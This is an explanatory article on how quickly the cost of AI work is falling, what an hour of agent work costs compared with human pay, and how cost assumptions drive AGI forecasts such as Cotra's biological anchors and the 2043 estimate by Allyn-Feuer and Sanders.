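To measure how fast AI gets cheaper, researchers have to hold the quality of the work fixed. Roodman and Bye did this by finding the cheapest model that could reach a given score at different dates, on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices have fallen an average of 13-fold a year since 2023, or 47% a quarter, according to Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*. They fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games.

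In their main example, the cost fell much faster than the average. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The cost had fallen 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year.

*The Price of Progress* fits a curve to the data instead. Its team multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price that any provider charged, and estimated

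ln P = a + b ln(S / (1 − S)) − rt

Here P is the cost of running the test, S is the share of correct answers and t is time in years. The term in S accounts for how hard it is to gain the last few points near 100%. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of eʳ each year. The team found that the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on a programming test. The programming result is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a price increase to a 32-fold fall.

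These figures leave out any model that did worse than an earlier, cheaper one. With all models included, the yearly falls shrink to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the variation comes from the choice of score. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. The cost of matching a very recent record can fall even faster. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* reports that GPT-5.4's level of performance became 13 times cheaper in four months, after OpenAI used GPT-5.6 to make its own operation more efficient. A forecast that assumes such a rate will continue for years will be far too optimistic.

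Changes in the price per token can overstate or understate changes in the cost of a task. An earlier Epoch AI estimate found that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but newer models often write many more tokens per question, so the cost per question can fall more slowly. Newer models can also use fewer tokens. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold, so the price per token must have almost tripled.

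Economists who build price indexes find much slower price declines because they look at the whole market instead of the cheapest model. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 4,605 test scores into one scale of ability and compared it with posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given ability fell about 40% a year. The prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year, because companies mostly keep old prices and release better models at similar prices. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar method on data from February 2024 to October 2026, gives heavily used models more weight, and finds that prices fell 71% a year.

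| Price that the estimate follows | Yearly fall | Wait for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model at a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Models that were not beaten on both score and price (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold | 3 to 4.3 years |
| Tokens at fixed ability, weighted by use (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 3.4-fold | 5.6 years |
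| Tokens at fixed ability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 14 years |
| Tokens from models already on sale (Zhu) | 1.07-fold | 99 years |

Zhu's estimate of a 40% annual fall is uncertain, ranging from 29% to 59% depending on the method. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models arrived, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026. Test questions that leak into training data add to the uncertainty. Leaving out six suspect tests hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the measured rate by more than half under two of the three methods.

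A company that wants one job done can choose the cheapest model that does it well enough, so the rates at the top of the table are closer to what it will experience. But those rates come from tests, and a model that matches an older one on a test can still be worse at messier work. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do unusually well on tests. Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task and could not establish one, but the data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some level in Epoch AI's dataset, which is too few to test the 13-fold figure. For ordinary work, about fivefold a year seems a safer assumption than 13-fold.

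*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the average price customers actually paid per token fell only 17% a year, because they kept moving to better models. Meanwhile, the cost of setting a new record on a test has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. If computing gets ten times cheaper but the next record takes 100 times as much of it, that record costs ten times as much as the last one. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending. How soon AI can first do a task therefore depends partly on how much someone is willing to spend on the attempt.

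### What an hour of AI work costs

Most test questions are short, while much office work takes hours or days. METR tracks performance on longer work by a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the software tasks that take a programmer two hours. Horizons have grown exponentially for about seven years.

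In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether the cost of an hour's worth of work has grown too. If the horizon triples in a year and the cost of a task at the horizon also triples, AI remains as competitive with people as before. If the cost grows faster, the leading models become more capable but less competitive. Ord compares this to Formula 1 racing, which shows what a car can do but not what is practical on the road.

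METR could not simply give Ord the costs, because it runs each model until extra spending stops helping, and sometimes long after that. He instead used a METR chart showing how the horizon grows with the spending limit for each task. If a limit of B dollars gives a horizon of h hours, the hourly cost is B/h. The hourly cost falls at first, because the horizon grows faster than the budget. It reaches its minimum at what Ord calls the sweet spot, where a 1% larger budget makes the horizon 1% longer. He puts the saturation point where a 1% larger budget makes the horizon only 0.1% longer.

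At the task lengths where they were most economical, the models cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the longest tasks they could handle. Grok 4's cost rose from 40 cents an hour to $13, and o3's from $40 to $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so making a task less than three times as long raised its total cost from about $10 to $240.

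Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects the practical use of AI agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. He acknowledges that the chart covers few models, that he did not plot cost against release date, and that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on o1, an expensive older model.

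### Counting the runs that succeeded

A critic of Ord's method used METR's records of individual runs to compare AI and human costs. For each model, the critic selected completed tasks close in length to the model's horizon, estimated the cost of each run from its token count, and divided it by the cost of having a person do the task. For recent leading models, the median was roughly 3%, and it did not rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. At Ord's human rate of $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60 an hour, well under the $25-an-hour ceiling that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set for transformative AGI.

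The two methods disagree because Ord's uses a spending limit and the other uses what a task typically costs. GPT-5 completed tasks that take a person one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needs a limit of over $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The limit has to cover the most expensive tasks, some of which take a person more than four hours, and success on those tasks raises the model's calculated horizon. Ord therefore divides a budget large enough for a very long task by the length of a shorter one. The critic estimates that this makes the hourly cost 9 to 64 times too high.

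The critic also tested the effect of capping spending at a set fraction of what a human would cost. The calculation multiplies the chance that a model completes a task of a given length by the chance that a successful run stays under the cap. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which the result is at least 50%. It doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was no cap or a cap as low as 1/32 of the human cost. Those doubling times correspond to 16-fold and 12-fold growth over a year.

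This is better evidence about the trend than Ord's chart, because it directly tests whether longer horizons have depended on bigger budgets. It is weaker evidence about the level of costs, because models may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them, and the 3% figure excludes failed runs. Including those runs raises the figure noticeably for o1 and o3, which spend heavily even when they fail. The strictest caps also leave fewer models in the comparison.

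Failures matter more to an employer than the price of computing. Suppose each attempt at a task costs 3% of what a person would charge, checking the result costs another 10%, and a person redoes the half that fail. The average cost per task is then 63% of the human cost.

| Cost of an AI attempt | Share of tasks completed | Total, as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 63% |
| 30% | 50% | 90% |
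| 3% | 80% | 33% |
| 0.3% | 50% | 60% |

Making computing ten times cheaper saves the employer less than three percentage points, while raising the success rate from 50% to 80% saves 30. If checking is harder and costs half as much as doing the work, the AI in the first row saves nothing.

### How long the expensive period lasts

Even if Ord's hourly costs are right, the delay they imply may be short. His chart shows what models cost when they were the best available. Epoch AI replies that the cost of matching an existing model then falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that pace, o3's cost of $350 an hour would fall to the human price of $120 in six to eight months. In Epoch AI's example, copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it. Two years later, the cost is $500 if costs fall tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fall fivefold.

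The delay will keep growing, as Ord expects, only if the hourly cost of the newest models keeps rising relative to human pay. If it doubled every year, the wait for an affordable version would grow by four or five months each year. That would matter a great deal to a forecast for 2040, but not much to one for 2028.

METR or another tester could settle most of the dispute by giving old and new models the same tasks and supporting software under several fixed spending limits, and recording the actual bill for every run, including the failures. Ord is right about the trend if the cost per completed task rises relative to human pay from one leading model to the next, and the critic is right if it stays flat. The tasks would also have to resemble paid work, including the checking, because a low cost on tasks that a computer can grade may not carry over to a legal brief. In Epoch AI's November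 test on its own work, the obstacle was still the AI's ability, regardless of price.

### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

The comparison so far assumes that a suitable model already exists and that an employer pays only to use it. Until recently, many firms had to pay for a custom system first. *Beyond AI Exposure*, a 2024 study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT, looked at computer vision, AI that interprets images. Among the visual tasks that AI could do, those worth automating at the costs of the time accounted for only about 23% of the wages that American employers paid for such work.

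The reason was mostly the fixed cost of developing a system, which is the same whether it replaces the work of five people or 5,000. Suppose a system that inspects parts costs $100,000 a year to develop and maintain, and each inspector is paid $60,000 a year and spends 5% of their time on work the system could do. The firm saves $3,000 a year per inspector, so it needs at least 34 inspectors to break even. Few small firms have that many. But if a supplier sells the same system to 1,000 firms with five inspectors each, it costs $20 a year per inspector. AI can therefore become cheaper than human labor at the same task years earlier for a large company than for a small one, and earlier still for a supplier that serves many firms.

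*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from MIT, includes the option of automating only part of a task. The researchers examined 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate the work has to be. They then estimated the cost of training a model to different levels of accuracy and how much human time each level would save.

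One way to estimate the time saved is to treat a task as a set of choices and measure how much uncertainty the AI removes. Suppose a worker sorts parts into eight equally common types. Picking one of eight takes three yes-or-no questions. If a model reliably narrows the choice to two types, one question remains, and the worker might save about two thirds of the time. Removing the last of the uncertainty usually costs the most, so it is often cheapest to let the AI do most of the sorting and leave the hard cases to a person.

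Li and colleagues find that a firm acting alone should automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks that AI could do, mostly by automating parts of tasks. The two studies define and measure this share differently, so the drop from 23% does not mean that automation has become less attractive since 2024. When all firms that do the same task use one system together, the proportion worth automating rises sharply, and the system usually takes over most of the task.

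Much of that sharing now happens through general-purpose models. A small firm can send a photograph to a model that a developer has already trained and pay a fraction of a cent or a few cents for the answer. For some tasks the answer is accurate enough, and the firm has no development costs. For others the firm still has to collect its own examples and train the model further, so the cost calculation in the 2024 study applies again.

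Even a firm that can use a general model without modifying it has some fixed costs. It has to connect the model to its cameras and records, test it, and change how its employees work. If this costs $30,000 a year and the model's answers cost $2,000, a tenfold fall in the price of AI lowers the total by less than 6%. A firm that saves $25,000 a year in wages would lose money on the system even if the answers were free.

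## Two forecasts that turn on cost: biological anchors and the 2043 estimate

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that somebody would be able to afford to train a world-changing AI model by about 2050. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. Both forecasts compare AI with the human brain to estimate when enough computation will be affordable, but their figures for how much a brain computes differ by a factor of about 100,000. At 2023 prices, a machine that matched Cotra's higher figure for the brain would cost $25 an hour to run, while one that matched the top of the later estimate would cost $2.5 million an hour.

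### Six guesses based on biology

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. She answered in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its numbers were still "very much in flux." She forecast the arrival of a *transformative model*, a single trained model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

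Nobody knew how much computation training such a model would take. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used the computation behind it as a guide for six estimates, which she called *biological anchors*.

A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Cotra assumed that each synapse fires about once a second and that each firing counts as one computer operation, which gives 10¹⁵ operations a second. In several calculations she used ten times that figure.

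The *lifetime anchor* counts what one brain computes from birth to age 32, which is about 10²⁴ operations over a billion seconds at the lower rate. Cotra's median for this anchor is 10,000 times higher, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The *evolution anchor* counts the computation of every animal's nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. The *genome anchor* assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

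The other three anchors assume an ordinary neural network that computes about as fast as a brain. Training it takes

C = F × H × N

operations. F is the number of operations per second of experience, N is the number of lessons the network needs, and H is the *horizon length*, the seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. One that learns to run a company might have to wait months, and if every lesson takes a thousand times as long, training needs a thousand times as much computation.

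| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOPs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network, up to 17 minutes per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Network with a genome-sized set of parameters | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network, up to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network, up to 32 years per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

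Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low.

### From a requirement to a date

The rest of the model is about cost. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Multiplied together, these rates mean that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025.

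The table shows how long it would take to get from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to several of the anchors at that rate and at the 10.7-fold rate that a later review found. It leaves out algorithmic gains between 2020 and 2025. It also leaves out Cotra's upper limits on each trend, which would delay the largest runs.

| Requirement | Wait at 2.5-fold a year | Wait at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ (lifetime) | 3 years | 1 year |
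| 10³² (short horizon) | 13 years | 5 years |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (medium horizon) | 20 years | 8 years |
| 10³⁷ (long horizon) | 26 years | 10 years |
| 10⁴¹ (evolution) | 36 years | 14 years |

Forecasters can extend past records of prices, efficiency and spending, but they have no such record for horizon length. Cotra called it her largest source of uncertainty, and price data cannot reduce it. It is a knowledge barrier that the model expresses as a number of FLOPs. This unknown requirement matters less when costs fall quickly. Moving from the short horizon to the long one delays the date by 13 years at the slower rate of decline, but by only five at the faster rate.

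Cotra's model, which combined all the anchors, gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for early dates, because regulation or another obstacle could intervene, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other methods by then. Cold Takes, a blog that explains the model, also warns that it does not pinpoint the most likely year.

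Cotra made her own assumptions about how spending would grow, whereas GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, derives spending from expected returns. In GATE, more computation automates more tasks, automation raises output, and investors keep buying chips as long as they expect the gain to justify the cost. Their willingness to pay therefore rises as AI's prospects improve, instead of growing at a fixed rate. But the modelers still have to assume how much computation it takes to automate a given share of the economy's tasks, which is the same unknown that Cotra tried to estimate from biology.

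### An input that was wrong and a date still open

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checked Cotra's inputs against newer figures from Epoch AI. Training compute was growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined 10.7-fold a year. Cotra had been fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

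Cotra relied mainly on one study of image-labeling models, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 68% a year. She lowered this rate because she thought researchers make faster progress on a narrow task with a clear score than they would on a transformative model. Astral Codex Ten explains that the study's task was already easy, and that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more gains remain. Cotra said that she spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

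The error greatly changes the result. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model that allows for AI speeding up AI research, and its median forecast was 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it two years later, the date moved to 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had objected to the whole method in 2021. He saw no reason why the computation in brains or evolution should predict how much engineers would need. He also expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an airplane in 1900 but people could by 1920. Cotra had estimated the cost of only one route to advanced AI, and he argued that if current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

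The two sides still disagree about who was right. Astral Codex Ten credits Yudkowsky with expecting an earlier date, but points out that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computation and steady gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from the same month, counts models that use more computation on each answer as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. It also argues that averaging several estimates helps only if each has some connection to reality, and doubts that an estimate based mostly on worms does.

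That criticism of the evolution anchor is fair, but the anchor had only a tenth of the weight. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. The bigger problem with the scoring is that AGI has not arrived. Both articles judge Cotra's date wrong mainly because most people their writers follow now expect an earlier one. So does Cotra, who had moved her median to 2040 by August 2022. But when the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts in spring 2026 about a similar milestone, the median answer was 2050.

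### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. They broke the goal into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. Multiplying the ten gives

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

The last column shows what the 0.4% would become if one step were certain and the others stayed the same.

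| Step | Type of obstacle | Chance | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | Knowledge | 60% | 0.7% |
| Learning faster than people do | Knowledge | 40% | 1.0% |
| Running costs under $25 an hour | Cost and unknown requirement | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, capable robots | Knowledge and cost | 60% | 0.7% |
| Enough chips and power | Cost and time | 46% | 0.9% |
| No delay from regulation | Choice | 70% | 0.6% |
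| No delay caused by AI itself | Choice | 90% | 0.4% |
| No delay from war | Outside event | 70% | 0.6% |
| No delay from pandemics | Outside event | 90% | 0.4% |
| No delay from depressions | Outside event | 95% | 0.4% |

Running costs matter most in the 2043 estimate. If they were certain to fall far enough and developers were certain to get the chips and power, the estimate would be 5.4%.

The 60% for algorithms is based on tasks that had turned out harder than experts expected, including driving, reading medical scans and simulating a roundworm with 302 neurons. Scientists have mapped every connection between the worm's neurons, but after a decade of work their simulated worms still could not crawl or eat.

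The 40% for learning speed reflects how long practice takes. A chef who improves a soufflé recipe after each attempt can't finish a hundred attempts sooner by thinking faster. People need 20 to 30 years of such practice to become chemists or lawyers, so an AI that learned the same way and was invented in the late 2030s would still be in training in 2043. To finish by then, an AI would have to learn from simulations, from recordings of people at work, or from many copies practicing at once.

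Outside events also greatly reduce the estimated probability of AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan, where TSMC made nearly all advanced AI chips. They thought such a war would have a 75% chance of delaying AGI past the deadline.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities below 100% tends to give a small result. To show that they had not rigged the method, they applied it to 2100 and got 41%. With that much time, learning speed stops being an obstacle, factories can expand, and most wars or depressions cause only a delay.

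### How much does a brain compute?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think Cotra's figure for the brain is too low, for two reasons. First, a real nerve cell is much more complicated than a unit in an artificial network. In one experiment, reproducing the signals of a single cell took an artificial network of about 1,000 units. Second, determining whether a cell fires takes computation even when it stays silent, and it could fire about 100 times a second. Multiplying Cotra's 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second by 1,000 and by 100 gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹.

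They estimate that a large buyer in 2023 could rent about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1 an hour. At that price, a brain's worth of computation would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

They did not assume that AGI would need this much. They considered ten possible requirements, each ten times the one before, and gave each a 10% chance. They gave hardware a 50% chance of improving tenfold, a 40% chance of improving 100-fold, a 6% chance of improving 1,000-fold, a 2% chance of improving at least 10,000-fold, and a 2% chance of not improving. The table shows how these guesses combine.

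| Operations a second for one AGI | Chance | Hardware gain that brings the cost below $25 an hour | Chance of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or fewer | 10% | 10-fold | 98% |
| 10¹⁷ | 10% | 100-fold | 48% |
| 10¹⁸ | 10% | 1,000-fold | 8% |
| 10¹⁹ | 10% | 10,000-fold | 2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | 60% | More than they considered plausible | – |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 15.6%, which they round to 16%. This figure is sensitive to the exact cost threshold. With a hardware gain ten times smaller, each of the first four rows costs exactly $25 an hour, which they count as a failure. Counting it as a success would raise the 16% to about 26% and the final result to 0.6%.

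In an online discussion of the essay, one critic said he doubted the brain estimate most. He argued that if it were a useful guide, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet AI already equals people on many measurable visual tasks. He also thought the many proteins in a synapse might keep it alive and working without adding much computation.

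Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer don't believe AI has to simulate nerve cells, and that AI is already far better than brains at some tasks. The table supports him, since nearly all of the 16% comes from cases in which AGI needs at most a thousandth of a brain's computation. The critic noticed this and withdrew part of the objection. But the range is still centered on the brain's computation. If the ten equally likely cases had been centered on Cotra's estimate, most of them would have been cheap enough.

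### Multiplying steps that depend on each other

The critic's other main objection was that the ten steps are not independent. Fast progress in one makes up for slow progress in another, and the same conditions may help with several at once.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a goal has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 3%. Now suppose AI research is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is 30%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A forecaster can still get this answer by multiplying, but only by using chances of 82% to 90% for the later steps, since success at the earlier steps suggests that research is fast.

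Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite Nate Silver's 2015 election forecast as a well-known example of this error. Silver identified six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and concluded that he had about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake by conditioning each estimate on the earlier steps. In a world close to AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster, but they also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war. Sanders gave the critic the same answer.

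That is the correct method, but they don't seem to have applied it fully to running costs. Their range includes systems that need 10²⁵ operations a second. Even if chips were 100 times cheaper than in 2023, running such a system would cost $250 million an hour, and researchers could hardly have developed and tested it by 2043. So the largest requirements should be less likely if the earlier steps have succeeded. Removing the five largest and spreading their probability over the rest would raise the 16% to 31%.

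The estimate may also count some difficulties twice. When asked about the 60% for algorithms, Sanders described it as the chance of having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. But learning time and computation are the next two steps in the estimate.

On learning speed, the critic pointed out that developers already train thousands of copies in parallel, and that people learn new physical skills within tens of hours. Sanders answered that real-world practice would still be slow and expensive, as it had been for driverless cars, but said he was open to a higher figure. If learning speed, running costs and chip supply all stopped being obstacles, the result would be 14%, near the bottom of the judges' range. Reaching the middle of that range would also require more optimism about algorithms, robots or world events.

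### Costs since 2023

Actual use suggests that AI can do some work with far less computation than a brain. According to the analysis of METR's records, recent leading models complete software tasks for about $3.60 an hour. At the 2023 price of computation, $3.60 an hour buys 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 1/70,000 of the lower brain estimate. If chips now give four times as much computation per dollar, the fraction is about 1/17,000. The true fraction is probably smaller, because the prices customers pay also cover the developer's other costs and profit.

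This is evidence against using the brain estimate for programming, but it doesn't settle the running-cost step, which is about a machine that can do nearly everything. Such a machine might need much more computation per hour, and the $3.60 doesn't include the cost of failed attempts or checking.

Hardware has improved faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. Their central projection was a 38-fold gain in 15 years, while the 49% a year that Epoch AI reports since 2023 would give nearly 400-fold over the same period. But even if a gain of at least 100-fold were certain, the 16% would rise only to 22%, because most of their doubt is about how much computation AGI needs.

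The supply of chips has also grown quickly. The 2043 estimate gave a 50% chance that production of chip wafers for AI could grow 36% a year for 15 years, and a 10% chance that it could grow 58% a year. Epoch AI estimated that installed computing capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year, which suggests that wafers were growing about 54% a year if each wafer's computing power improves as fast as price-performance. But that rate covers only a few years, and rising costs make it hard to sustain for 15.

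### The same technology under different definitions

The contest defined AGI as AI that developers can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less." Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the limit at $25 an hour, including the robot body and a share of the training cost. This was generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earned less. They were stricter about scale, reading the definition to mean that AGI must already be in wide use by 2043. They based the chip and power step on machines doing a tenth of the world's work. The contest's wording describes what AI can do, so a reader could reasonably drop that step.

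Surveys use other definitions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard. They told respondents to consider whether this would be feasible, not whether employers would adopt it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. Its superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.

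| Forecast | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Somebody can afford to train a transformative model | Median 2052 |
| Contest judges, 2023 | AI can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less | About 10% to 45% by 2043 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | The same, in wide use and under $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2047 |
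| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if this century |

The two answers in Grace's survey are 69 years apart, although both questions require machines to be better and cheaper. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap therefore can't come from the cost requirement or from different views of the technology. Respondents seem to imagine something harder when they think about whole jobs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out a similar inconsistency in an earlier survey in the same series, in which AI researchers gave a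 later date for automating their own job than for automating all human tasks.

Removing steps from the ten-step forecast gives an estimate of how much a change of definition matters when the forecasters stay the same. A forecast limited to non-physical work does not need the step about robots. If the forecast also considers only ability, with no limit on running costs and no requirement for wide use, two more steps drop out. The probabilities of the remaining seven steps multiply to 9%, more than twenty times the original 0.4%.
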